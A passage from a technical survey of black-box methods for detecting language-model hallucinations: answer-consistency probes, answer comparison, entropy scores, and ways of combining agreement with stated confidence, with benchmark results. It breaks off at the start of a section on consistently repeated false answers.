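Indirect questions work best when they ask for a detail with many plausible answers but only one correct one, such as who wrote a paper. Joo and colleagues left out questions like which of two actors was born first, because a model can get them right by luck.

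In the 3691 example, the verdict was "not prime" every time, but the supposed divisors changed from 7 and 13 to 7 and 19. A probe that asked for the divisors and compared them would have found a discrepancy without rewording the question.

InterrogateLLM (2024) works backward from the answer to the question. After the model answers a question, it receives only that answer in new sessions and has to reconstruct the question. Software then measures how closely the reconstructions resemble the original. If someone asks for the cast of a film and gets the real cast, the model should be able to identify the film from the list. An invented cast is more likely to lead to a different film each time.

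Reconstructing a question from its answer works only if the answer is specific enough to identify the question. "1912" could answer thousands of questions, so failing to recover the original is weak evidence about whether the date is right. A list of five actors is much more specific.

Working backwards might also expose some errors that a model repeats consistently. If someone asked GPT-4 what Hillier and Lieberman wrote, it would probably name their real operations-research textbook, not the invented one it had credited to them. But the real and invented titles are very similar, so a comparison based on general similarity could still count them as a match.

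### Comparing two answers

All these probes need a way to decide whether two answers match, and a poor comparison can undo a good probe.

*Word overlap* takes the least compute to measure. ROUGE-L can compare a model's answers with one another, but it has the same weaknesses here as in labelling answers. It works for names and short phrases in a fixed format. However, it scores "Paris" and "the French capital" as unrelated and barely distinguishes "She was born in 1912" from "She was born in 1921".

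*Embeddings* handle synonyms better. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. Two sentences about the same person's birth will score as similar even if they give different years. Wang and Zhang warn that similar answers can disagree on a crucial detail, and that answers that look different may not contradict each other.

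A language model can compare the answers directly, as in SAC3 and the best version of SelfCheckGPT. It can ignore differences in phrasing and focus on the relevant detail, if the prompt specifies that detail. This requires an extra call for each comparison, unless one prompt covers several pairs.

*An entailment model* is smaller and faster. It produces three raw scores, for entailment, contradiction and neither. The SelfCheckGPT version drops the "neither" score and calculates the probability of contradiction from the other two:

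$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+e^{n}}$$

where $c$ is the raw score for contradiction and $n$ the raw score for entailment. This can mislead when a sample simply doesn't mention the fact in question. Suppose the raw scores are 0 for contradiction, −1 for entailment and 4 for neither. With all three in the calculation, the probability of contradiction is about 2%. Without the third, it is 73%, even though the model's clear verdict was that the two texts neither agree nor conflict. This matters most for long answers, because no two biographies mention all the same facts.

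Joo and colleagues subtract the entailment score from the contradiction score, which produces the same ranking as the formula for any single pair. In one of their examples, GPT-3 was asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake. It first answered "Rachel, NV", which matched the reference answer, and then "Las Vegas, Nevada". The entailment model rated the two answers as strongly consistent, although they name different places. The detector correctly accepted the first answer, but only because of this error.

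### From matches to a score

Suppose a model answers a question five times. Three answers give 1912, one gives 1915 and one gives 1921. There are several ways to express how far they agree:

- The *majority share* is the size of the largest group divided by the number of answers, here 3/5, or 0.6.
- The share of *matching pairs* is 3 of 10. Five answers make ten pairs, and only the three pairs within the 1912 group match.
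- The *entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. With $p_k$ for the share of answers in group $k$, it is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 if all five answers match and $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats if all five differ.

Semantic entropy is entropy computed over groups of answers that have the same meaning. The usual rule puts two answers in one group if each entails the other, so "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" belong together. Requiring entailment in both directions keeps a vague answer apart from a specific one. For example, "She was born in Vienna in 1912" entails "She was born in Vienna", but not vice versa, so the two answers go in separate groups.

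Semantic entropy comes in two versions. The version Joo and colleagues describe adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, so it needs token probabilities. The version in Wang and Zhang's survey counts the answers in each group, as in the example, so it is a black-box method.

Five answers can form groups in only seven ways:

| Group sizes | Majority share | Matching pairs | Entropy (nats) |
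|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 3 of 10 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 2 of 10 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 of 10 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0 of 10 | 1.61 |

Matching pairs and entropy put these patterns in the same order, so they always give the same AUC when there are five answers and the groups are the same. The majority share is equal for some of the patterns, which adds ties. With six answers, matching pairs and entropy can differ. For instance, groups of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have as many matching pairs as groups of 2, 2 and 2, but a higher entropy.

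The grouping usually matters more than the formula. If all five answers mean 1912 but the comparison fails to recognise two of the phrasings, the groups become 3, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.95. Strict grouping also assumes that two answers that match a third will match each other. But "1910" and "1912" may both match "around 1911" without matching each other, so the groups can depend on which answers the software compares first. Wang and Zhang describe several newer measures that use the pairwise scores instead of groups, so that partial matches count in part.

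Another limitation of entropy is that it describes the question rather than any particular answer. In the example, the entropy is 0.95 whether the user received 1912 or 1921. A score that counts how many of the other four answers agree with the user's would be 2 of 4 for 1912 and 0 of 4 for 1921. SelfCheckGPT and SAC3 both compare the user's answer with others in this way, which suits a detector that has to judge one answer.

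### When true answers fail the probe

Joo and colleagues' figures roughly show how often a model changes its answer about something it knows. Between 10% and 17% of correct answers changed across the four openings they tried. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the change is just as bad for the user.

False alarms make up a larger share of any detector's warnings as models improve. If a model answered 90% of questions correctly, and "I am not sure but it could be" changed its answers as often as it did on HotpotQA, two-thirds of the probe's warnings would be false alarms.

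Sometimes the first answer is better than the samples used to check it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly answered a question about senators at temperature 0, but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong and so counted as evidence against the true answer. A lower sampling temperature would reduce such cases, but it would also make false answers look more consistent.

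Another problem is that a model may have learned that a paper exists but not who wrote it, as probably happened with the eight real titles on which ChatGPT scored 0 in the reference study. Asking for an easier detail, such as the paper's topic, would let invented papers pass as well, because the title usually reveals the topic. Adding clues to the prompt might instead help the model retrieve what it has learned. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) asked models about people and organisations and found that detection generally improved as the prompt included more related names. For people, the benefit levelled off at about 20 names.

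Questions with several right answers cause a different problem. If a user asks for a novel by Charles Dickens in five separate sessions, the model might give five different novels, all correct, with the highest possible entropy. Better grouping won't help because the answers really do differ. Testing each answer separately does help, because a question like "Who wrote *Hard Times*?" has one right answer that an ordinary probe can check. The 2022 technique, which shows a model several of its own answers and asks whether one of them is true, also avoids the problem, provided the model judges that answer on its merits and not just by how often it appears.

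For long answers, Wang and Zhang describe a method that splits all the samples into claims and builds a network linking each claim to the samples that support it. A claim scores well if it is close to many samples and other claims in the network. Two biographies can then include different facts without every difference counting as a contradiction. However, a true but obscure fact that appears in only one sample still scores badly.

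Paraphrases can change the meaning of a question. "When was the bridge built?" and "When did the bridge open?" may have different right answers, in which case a model that answers both correctly will appear inconsistent. SAC3 removes such questions and SPUQ gives them less weight, but both methods must first detect the change. SPUQ measures similarity with embeddings, which could easily rate "Was she born before 1900?" and "Was she born after 1900?" as nearly identical. A language model is more likely to detect that reversal, but it could still miss the difference between building a bridge and opening it.

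Finally, a model may refuse to answer some versions of a question. Joo and colleagues found that "It must be" sometimes led GPT-3 to write that the question was "impossible to answer" without more information. In one case, GPT-3 had first answered "Lawyer" when the correct answer was a professional boxer, so counting the refusal as disagreement correctly flagged the error. The same rule would have wrongly flagged a true first answer.

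Refusals can also hide disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues had two smaller models answer the senator questions as a cross-check, those models often refused, and the check caught only 21% of the false answers with one model and 46% with the other. A false answer counted as caught if more than half the comparisons disagreed with it, so the scoring can't have treated most of the refusals as disagreement.

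The reference study handled refusals by giving an overlap of 0 to any pair that contained one. For general questions, counting refusals separately is safer. If a model answers "1912" twice and refuses three times, ordinary grouping gives a majority share of 0.6, and the majority is a refusal. It is more informative to report that both actual answers agree and that 60% of the replies were refusals, though a user then needs a rule for combining the two figures.

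Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, conclude that consistency methods struggle with subtle factual errors and depend heavily on prompt variety and sampling settings. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the probe, the temperature, the comparison method and how refusals were counted.

### Does consistent detail show that an item was in the training data?

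If a model describes a person in the same way every time, it is tempting to conclude that it read about that person in training. With most models, outsiders can't check this because the training data is secret. Zhu and Yang used five open models trained only on RedPajama, a public collection of text, so they could search most of it. (One part, a set of books, is no longer available because of copyright complaints.)

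The researchers took 1,000 people and 1,000 organisations from the Wikipedia articles in the collection. They also invented an equal number of names by joining half of one real name to half of another, and removed any that appeared together with their clues in the searchable data. Each prompt contained a name, a list of related names as clues, and a question about who or what the name referred to. The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, borrowed from techniques for interviewing witnesses and suspects, and compared the replies using embeddings.

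These are the AUCs for one of the models, OpenLLaMA 7B, with the average similarity between replies as the score:

| What changed between prompts | People | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.964 | 0.886 |
| Order of the clues | 0.967 | 0.861 |
| Selection of clues | 0.968 | 0.883 |
| Number of clues, increasing by one each time | 0.872 | 0.807 |
| One clue replaced by an unrelated name | 0.910 | 0.760 |

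Training a classifier on the similarities only raised the best result for people to 0.970, so simple averaging was nearly as good. Changing the prompt worked little better than changing the temperature, whereas rewording improved results in SAC3. The questions here are more open, so replies may diverge enough without rewording.

Zhu and Yang suggest that organisations are harder because the training data mentions them in many scattered and generic contexts, while information about a person tends to be concentrated in a few texts. If so, a model can have seen an organisation's name many times and still describe it inconsistently, which makes inconsistency weak evidence that something was absent from the training data.

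The high AUCs are also less useful for accusing a model's developer of using particular data, where false alarms are a serious problem. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of invented people, changing the order of the clues identified 31% of the real ones and changing the selection of clues identified 70%, even though the two methods had nearly equal AUCs. These percentages are unstable because 1% of the 200 invented people in the test is only two people.

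A more serious problem is that the real and invented names came with different kinds of clues. The clues for a real person all came from that person's Wikipedia article, so they belonged together, while each clue for an invented person came from a different, randomly chosen article. Given the clues Vienna, Sigmund Freud and several psychoanalysts, a model could describe almost any name as a Viennese psychoanalyst in every session, even if it had never encountered that name. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the consistency comes from having learned about the person and how much from the coherence of the clues.

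A test on the larger Qwen2.5 72B strengthens this suspicion. When given an invented name with unrelated clues, the model often replied that the list looked like a random assortment of names, so the clues alone were enough to identify the invented names. These disclaimers resembled one another, which raised the agreement scores of names that were presumably absent from the training data. The best AUC for this model was 0.938, but its training data isn't public, so nobody can verify which people appeared in it.

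A fairer test would supply clues about invented people that are as coherent as those supplied about real ones. If the model's replies were then equally consistent for both, the agreement would reflect the clues. If its replies about invented people remained inconsistent, consistent detail would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned about the person. The 2023 reference study comes closer to this test because its author question supplied no clues beyond the title, though a title that resembles a famous one can itself be a clue.

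## Combining the two signals into one score

The 2023 reference study took the plain average of its direct-question score and its agreement score. Later methods give the two signals unequal weights, adjust one before combining them, multiply them, or learn the combination from labelled answers.

### Fixed weights

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller published in 2024, is an early example. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe its two parts, which work roughly like this:

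1. The model answers the question, and software then collects several more answers to the same prompt.
2. Software compares the original answer with each of the others in two ways: whether the texts match exactly, and how likely an entailment model rates a contradiction. A weighted average of the two comparisons gives the agreement score $A$.
3. The same model receives its original answer and judges it correct, incorrect or uncertain. These verdicts count as 1, 0 and 0.5, which gives the direct-question score $D$.

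Wang and Zhang give the combined score as

$$C = 0.7A + 0.3D$$

With these weights, changing the verdict from "incorrect" to "correct" raises the combined score by the same amount as increasing the agreement score by 0.43. An answer with an agreement score of 0.9 and a verdict of "incorrect" gets a combined score of 0.63, so it ranks above an answer with an agreement score of 0.4 and a verdict of "correct", which gets 0.58.

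Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) weight the two signals equally in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They need no separate verdict because the model ends each answer with a confidence from 1 to 100. Suppose five replies to a question about a birth year are 1912 (confidence 90), 1912 (80), 1912 (70), 1915 (90) and 1921 (40). The majority answer is 1912, so the agreement score is 3/5, or 0.6. The stated confidence is the average over the three replies that answered 1912, which is 80 out of 100, or 0.8. The combined score is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.7.

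The reply that gave 1915 with a confidence of 90 lowers the agreement score, but its confidence isn't used. This seems to waste useful information, because a model that is as confident in 1915 as in 1912 doesn't know the answer, and a good score should reflect that.

### Dividing confidence among rival answers

DiNCo, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence (2026), uses this information. The model produces several candidate answers with a stated confidence for each. The candidate with the highest confidence becomes the answer, and the rest become its distractors. Software then divides the answer's confidence by the total confidence that the model spread over incompatible candidates. If $s(y)$ is the stated confidence in the answer $y$ and $y'$ runs over the distractors, the normalized confidence is

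$$N = \frac{s(y)}{\max\bigl(1,\; s(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')\,u(y')\,c(y')\bigr)}$$

An entailment model supplies the two weights. The weight $u$ is small for a distractor that repeats another, so rewordings of the same distractor don't count several times. The weight $c$ is the probability that the distractor contradicts the answer, so a distractor that is merely vaguer than the answer counts for little. Taking the maximum with 1 ensures that normalizing never raises a confidence.

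Suppose a model gives the answer "1912" a confidence of 0.9, and gives the distractors "1915", "in 1915" and "1921" confidences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The two versions of 1915 imply each other, so each gets $u = 0.5$. All three distractors fully contradict "1912", so the denominator is $0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.3$. Normalizing lowers the confidence in "1912" from 0.9 to 0.39. If the model had given each distractor only 0.05, the denominator would be 1 and the confidence would stay at 0.9.

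DiNCo then averages $N$ and an agreement score from repeated sampling, weighting them equally. If the agreement score were 0.6, the combined score would be 0.50 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

The normalization corrects for a model's overconfidence across all answers, but it doesn't help when the model assigns high confidence to one false answer and low confidence to all the alternatives.

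### Multiplying instead of averaging

When the two signals are averaged, a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other, but when they are multiplied, either signal alone can bring the score close to zero.

SteerConf (2025) multiplies three numbers. It asks the same question under several prompts that push the model towards caution or boldness, and records an answer and a stated confidence each time. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidences, and $A$ is the share of replies that give the most common answer, then

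$$C = \mu \cdot \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu} \cdot A$$

The middle factor lowers the score when the confidence varies a lot between prompts. Take five replies with confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, four of which give the same answer. The mean confidence is 0.77, the middle factor is 0.83 and the agreement is 0.8, so the score, which is their product, is 0.51. The plain average of the mean confidence and the agreement would be 0.79. Because none of the three factors can exceed 1, the product tends to be low. This doesn't matter for ranking, but it can make the score badly calibrated.

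UF Calibration (2024), a method for multiple-choice questions, also multiplies two factors. One falls as the sampled answers spread out over the options. The other measures how consistently the model chooses an option, by replacing that option with "all other options are wrong" and checking whether the model still chooses it.

### Learning the combination from labelled answers

None of these five methods needs labelled answers to produce a score. Two others do. Bouchard and Chauhan, who work at the American health company CVS Health, released a software toolkit called UQLM that converts many different detectors to a common scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

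$$C = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the score from detector $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The software tunes the weights on a set of graded answers supplied by the user. Some detectors in the toolkit use token probabilities, so the combined method is black-box only if every detector in it is.

Bouchard and Chauhan found that the tuned average usually beat its components on question-answering tests. The ranking of the individual detectors varied widely between datasets, although agreement and token-probability scores consistently beat asking a model to judge the answer. Del and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence beat agreement on most of their tasks. A weight that suits one model and type of question may therefore suit another poorly, which is the main argument for tuning.

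In *HalluCounter*, Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025) train a classifier rather than a set of weights. An entailment model compares each of several answers with the question and with the other answers, producing six numbers per answer. The classifier uses these numbers to judge each answer, and the majority verdict decides whether the language model is hallucinating on that question. The comparison with the question takes the place of a direct question, but it measures whether an answer fits the question rather than whether it is correct. For example, "Paris" is a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" but still fits the question because it is a city.

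The training data consisted of six models' answers to questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and from several collections of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Another language model labelled the answers, and its labels matched people's labels on 89.4% of the 500 answers that people had checked. With three answers per question, the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 across seven *Jeopardy!* test sets and from 0.54 to 0.77 across seven from the other collections. Using ten answers instead of three changed these values by at most 0.02.

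Urlana and colleagues report that their method beat SelfCheckGPT by an average of 10%, but SelfCheckGPT isn't trained on labelled answers, so the comparison mostly shows that labels help. They also report an average confidence of over 90%, but this is the share of the classifier's verdicts that match the majority verdict, so a classifier that flagged every answer would score 100%.

### When two signals beat one

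To see what the gain from averaging depends on, suppose that a score is normally distributed among true items and among false ones, with the same standard deviation in both groups and means $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Now average two such scores with the same AUC. The gap between the means stays the same, but the spread shrinks because some of the errors cancel. If the correlation between the two scores is $\rho$ among items of the same kind (true with true, false with false), the standard deviation of the average is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times the original one. The AUC of the average is therefore

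$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})\right)$$

The middle column shows the values this gives for two scores with an AUC of 0.80 each. The last column keeps the first score's AUC at 0.80 but lets the second's vary, and shows how good the second score must be before averaging the two improves on using the first alone.

| Correlation of errors | AUC of the average of two equal scores | AUC the second score needs |
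|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. Real scores are rarely normally distributed, and scores with only a few possible values are far from it.

The same reasoning shows why adding a different kind of question can be better than repeating the same one. If repeated measurements of one signal have errors that correlate at 0.5, even an unlimited number of them raises the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.88. Two measurements with independent errors are enough to reach 0.88.

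The correlation that matters is the one among true items and among hallucinated items, measured separately. Any two useful detectors will correlate across a mixed set because both tend to give true items higher scores. Measuring the correlation within each group requires labels.

### Three reasoning models on 17 tasks

Del and colleagues provide the most detailed test of an equally weighted average. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, three openly released reasoning models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. (In these names, "20b" means 20 billion parameters.) They used 17 tasks, with three in mathematics, eight in science and technology, and six in humanities, a label that here also covers law, business and psychology. Most questions were multiple choice, and some mathematics questions asked for a number.

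The researchers collected ten replies per question. They then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of them at random and calculated the AUC each time, which reduces the influence of lucky draws. These are the averages over models and tasks:

| Subject | Score | 1 reply | 2 replies | 5 replies | 8 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
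| | Agreement | | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and technology | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Agreement | | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score with two replies did better on average than either signal alone with eight. Del and colleagues therefore recommend drawing one extra reply and combining the signals. The result held for 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were law, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond, and the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

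The mathematics figures depend heavily on the AIME, which contributes only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average. With two replies, gpt-oss-20b got 95.8% of those problems right, leaving only two or three wrong answers for calculating an AUC, so the standard deviation of its AUC for stated confidence was 0.23. Without the AIME, the combined score for two replies averages 0.816 in mathematics and stated confidence for eight replies averages 0.812, so the combined score's advantage almost disappears. Its gain over a single stated confidence shrinks from 0.129 to 0.079, not far above the 0.064 in the other two groups. The evidence that the two signals complement each other especially well in mathematics is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

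The choice of prompt may also have made the combination look better by comparison. In the main tests, the prompt told the model to reflect on how certain it felt without solving the problem again. In a comparison of six ways to ask for confidence, that prompt averaged 0.694 in mathematics, while simply asking for a number averaged 0.732. Stated confidence would have been a stronger baseline with the simpler prompt, although Del and colleagues write that the change doesn't affect their conclusions.

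All the scores were weak on law, where the models answered only about half of the questions correctly. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.574 with one reply and 0.594 with eight. Agreement did better, at 0.614 with two replies and 0.668 with eight, and the combined score reached 0.654 with two and 0.681 with eight. Adding stated confidence to agreement therefore gained only 0.013 with eight replies, which is expected because stated confidence was close to guessing.

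### How much of the gain comes from ties

With two replies, the agreement score is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. Most pairs of a right and a wrong answer will therefore tie on agreement, and each tie counts half a point towards the AUC.

Suppose a model's two answers match on 95% of the questions it gets right and 54% of those it gets wrong. These rates are made up, but they give an AUC of about 0.706, the published average for mathematics. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, consistency ranks the right answer higher in about 44% of pairs, ranks it lower in 3%, and ties in the rest. If we use stated confidence only to break the ties, and it ranks those pairs as well as it ranks pairs in general (0.734), the AUC rises to about 0.83. That is most of the way from 0.706 to the published 0.842.

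The normal model fits worse. Even assuming independent errors and the best possible weights, it predicts an average of only about 0.81 for these tasks. This is probably because mismatches between two answers are rare but strong evidence of an error, and a normal distribution doesn't describe such a signal.

Breaking ties is a real improvement, because the AUC would not rise unless the stated confidence contained information. But the agreement score was partly at a disadvantage because of its coarse scale, and another informative tie-breaker might have raised the AUC by a similar amount. With eight replies, agreement takes more values, and the combined score's lead over the better single signal in mathematics falls from 0.108 to 0.070. So ties explain some of the gain but probably not all of it.

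Del and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the two signals. As the correlation argument predicts, it was lowest where combining helped most, with two replies and in mathematics, and it rose as they added replies. However, they calculated it over right and wrong answers together, and a two-valued score based on two randomly sampled replies will correlate weakly with almost anything.

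### Choosing the weights

When Del and colleagues varied the weight on agreement from 0 to 1, the AUC barely changed over a wide range. It dropped only near the two ends, where one signal gets almost no weight. They conclude that equal weights are good enough.

With two replies, part of this result follows from the arithmetic. If stated confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1, then at equal weights every question with matching answers scores at least as high as every question with differing answers. Giving agreement more weight can't change the order until its weight reaches 1, when confidence no longer breaks ties. The flat curve for five and eight replies is better evidence because agreement can then take more than two values.

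A signal's influence on the combined score depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, so two signals weighted 0.5 each can have unequal influence. Suppose agreement has a standard deviation of 0.25 over a set of questions, while the model states a confidence between 85% and 100% nearly every time, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a plain average, agreement then has five times the influence. Dividing each score by its standard deviation, or replacing it with its rank, before averaging gives the two signals equal influence. This requires a batch of items to compare but no labels.

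Labels are necessary to find out whether an equal footing is right. If the scores are normal and have equal spreads, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ for their gaps between true and false items, the best weights are in the ratio

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{d_1 - \rho\, d_2}{d_2 - \rho\, d_1}$$

If the two signals' errors are independent, each signal's weight should be proportional to how well it separates the items. As the correlation $\rho$ between the errors rises, the weaker signal should get less weight. It should get none once its separation $d_2$ falls to $\rho\, d_1$, where $d_1$ is the stronger signal's separation.

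A small set of labelled answers doesn't determine the weights very precisely. With 100 graded answers, half of them wrong, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing weights on the same answers is more precise, but with so few labels a user could still easily mistake noise for a better weight. Giving the two signals equal influence is a sensible starting point unless the labelled answers show that one is much worse than the other.

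### Where combined scores lose

Wang and Zhang's 2026 benchmark compares combined scores with a wider range of other methods. It covers 24 black-box methods, four models and four datasets. It uses 500 test questions per dataset, and five samples for methods that need them. Three of the datasets have open-ended questions, and the fourth is the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

The table shows the average AUC over the open-ended datasets, then each model's results on TriviaQA. The "divided" confidence scores for several candidate answers and "none of the above" must sum to 1.

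| Method | Average | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.722 | 0.737 | 0.692 | 0.735 | 0.787 |
| Divided confidence, one reply | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.701 | 0.802 | 0.833 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.722 | 0.724 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| DiNCo, simplified | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.789 | 0.806 | 0.780 |
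| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.781 | 0.773 |
| Divided confidence, five replies | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.863 |

SteerConf has the highest average, but it leads five replies with divided confidence by only 0.001. Combining two signals doesn't always beat using one good signal, since BSDetector does slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT, which uses agreement alone, and barely better than a single reply with divided confidence.

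The TriviaQA results suggest why. SelfCheckGPT beats a single stated confidence by at least 0.10 for the two Qwen models but loses by 0.06 for GPT-5-mini. BSDetector always gives agreement a weight of 0.7, so its results stay within 0.02 of SelfCheckGPT's for all four models, whether or not agreement is the better signal. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, which could cause the comparison software to miss matching answers. If so, a better comparison method would improve the combined scores too.

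GPT-5-mini's results are also the strongest evidence against combined scores. On TriviaQA, all three combined scores had a lower AUC than a single plain stated confidence. The model got about 88% of the questions right, leaving only about 58 wrong answers, so each AUC is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The differences for DiNCo and SteerConf are well within that range, but the gap of about 0.16 between BSDetector and five replies with divided confidence is outside it.

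Scores from repeating a direct question may partly reflect agreement among the replies. Wang and Zhang score an answer by grouping the replies by meaning and averaging the confidence for each group, and they note that a few inconsistent replies can noticeably lower the result. The most successful "direct" method in the table is therefore not purely direct. Wang and Zhang also tested a modified version of DiNCo, replacing its procedure for finding distractors with a single prompt that asks for five candidates.

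On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, SteerConf had an average AUC of 0.765, slightly above the 0.758 for one stated confidence and below the 0.809 for five. UF Calibration reached 0.856, about level with the best method in that test, which has the model argue for each option before it divides its confidence among them. Both methods use a fixed list of options, which a user checking a citation doesn't have. Wang and Zhang did not run BSDetector or DiNCo on this dataset.

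The calibration failure was more severe. On CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, GPT-5-mini's answers under SteerConf were right 96% of the time, yet the score's expected calibration error was 0.44, compared with 0.05 for BSDetector. The most cautious prompts pushed the model's confidence far too low, and multiplying the signals lowered the score further. On average over the open-ended tests, though, SteerConf (0.16) and BSDetector (0.17) were about equally badly calibrated, DiNCo was better at 0.13, and five replies with divided confidence were best at 0.09.

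### The cost in model replies

These counts include the reply that contains the answer. For BSDetector and DiNCo, the counts are based on how Wang and Zhang ran the methods.

| Method | Replies per question | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or divided confidence, once | 1 | No |
| Equal average in Del and colleagues | 2 or more | No |
| HalluCounter | 3 or more | Yes, for training |
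| SteerConf | One per prompt, so 5 with five prompts | No |
| DiNCo, simplified | 6 | No |
| BSDetector | 7 | No |
| 2023 reference study | 36, plus the title | No |
| UQLM | Depends on the detectors | Yes, to tune the weights |

Every method needs labelled answers if the user wants a threshold with a known error rate.

Del and colleagues let their models write up to 60,000 tokens per reply, so one extra reply from a reasoning model can use more tokens than dozens of "yes" or "no" answers. A stated confidence adds only a few tokens to a reply that the model is writing anyway. This favours their design over BSDetector's for reasoning models, provided the confidence in the same reply is as informative as a separate verdict. Del and colleagues also tested separate verdicts by having the model read the whole chain of reasoning in a second pass. The best such prompt gained at most 0.02 over the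 best one-pass prompt in any subject group, much less than the gain from a second complete reply.

BSDetector, DiNCo and HalluCounter also run an entailment model. In the example with three distractors, DiNCo needs about a dozen comparisons to set its weights. These comparisons take much less compute than generating replies from a large model, but the user has to install and run another program.

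More replies don't help every signal equally. When Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples for the smallest Qwen model, agreement scores generally improved with more samples, while stated confidence went up and down. In Del and colleagues' tests outside mathematics, most of the improvement in stated confidence came from the first five replies. Someone who can get two replies should probably combine the signals, while someone limited to one should ask for several candidate answers with confidences that sum to 1. In Wang and Zhang's open-ended tests, that method was nearly as good as BSDetector with seven replies.

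### From exam questions to fabricated facts

Del and colleagues used test questions that have answers, but a fabricated reference has no correct author list. This changes what both signals measure.

Agreement between two replies should be more informative when a model invents details than when it answers multiple-choice questions. If a model picks at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, two wrong answers match a third of the time, whereas two invented lists of authors hardly ever match by chance. The low AUC for agreement between two replies may therefore understate how useful two author questions would be, at least when the model doesn't tend to repeat the same wrong answer.

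Mathematics also differs from citations because each reply from a reasoning model works the problem out again, possibly by a different route, and two routes to the same number support each other. A model can't work out who wrote a paper by reasoning, so a longer chain of reasoning gives it more text to condition on but no new information about the authors. Two replies may match because the title resembles a famous one. Stated confidence is also less informative for citations, since a model can check its algebra before it writes a number but can't check a citation from memory.

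The two signals' errors may also overlap less for references. In Del and colleagues' design, the answer and the confidence come from the same reply, so one persuasive but faulty chain of reasoning can affect both. The 2023 study used separate sessions for questions about a paper's existence and its authors, which draw on partly different knowledge. If that makes the errors less correlated, combining the signals should help more.

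TriviaQA is the closest match among these benchmarks because its questions call for recall. On TriviaQA, SteerConf did best on the two Qwen models, while repeated direct questions did best on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, which answered far more questions correctly than the smaller Qwen model. But TriviaQA asks about real people and events, so its wrong answers are mostly mistakes about things that exist. DiNCo looks well suited to invented items, since a model asked for five possible author lists for a made-up paper might give all five similar confidence. Testing this would require running the models of 2026 on a set of real and invented titles like the one from 2023.

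## False answers that stay consistent

A model often gives consistent answers about an item it hasn't learned, whereas consistency probes assume that its answers will vary. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked the model LLaDA three times which sport Masahito Noto plays. LLaDA answered "baseball" each time, but Noto plays football. An agreement score can't distinguish a consistent error like this from a fact that the model knows.

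### How common they are

The number of consistent false answers depends on how strictly one defines "consistent". *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) requires all 16 answers to match. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) studies "stubborn hallucinations" and uses fewer answers at a higher temperature.

| Study | Answers collected | What counts as repeated |
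|---|---|---|
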